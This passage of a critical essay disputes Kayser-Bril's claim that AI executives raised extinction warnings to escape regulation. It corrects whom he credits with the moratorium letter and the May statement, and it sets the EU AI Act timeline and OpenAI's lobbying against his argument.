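Nearly all the people he cites are executives. He attributes the call for a moratorium to "some executives, including Elon Musk", but a nonprofit wrote that letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. He attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the scientists Hinton and Bengio signed it too. Leaving out the scientists makes the warnings look much more like a business strategy.

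Kayser-Bril assumes that politicians would otherwise have kept their attention on discrimination and deepfakes. ChatGPT and Hinton's departure from Google make that doubtful. He also thinks the executives more likely saw the power of an existing story than planned it together, which would mean that something else had already made the story powerful.

If executives talked about extinction to escape regulation, European law should have become weaker soon afterwards. But the version of the AI Act agreed in December 2023 added duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Commission did not propose its main package of delays and simplifications until November 2025. Kayser-Bril's evidence of motive is that Musk once promoted an imaginary transport system to stop a Californian railway, but California started building the railway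 in 2015.

Part of his claim is right. Von der Leyen praised the companies' voluntary rules moments after mentioning extinction, so the warnings did not stop her from trusting the people who gave them. OpenAI also tried to weaken the European law. In a paper it sent to European officials in September 2022, which TIME published in June 2023, the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Kayser-Bril associates this kind of reassurance with tobacco companies.
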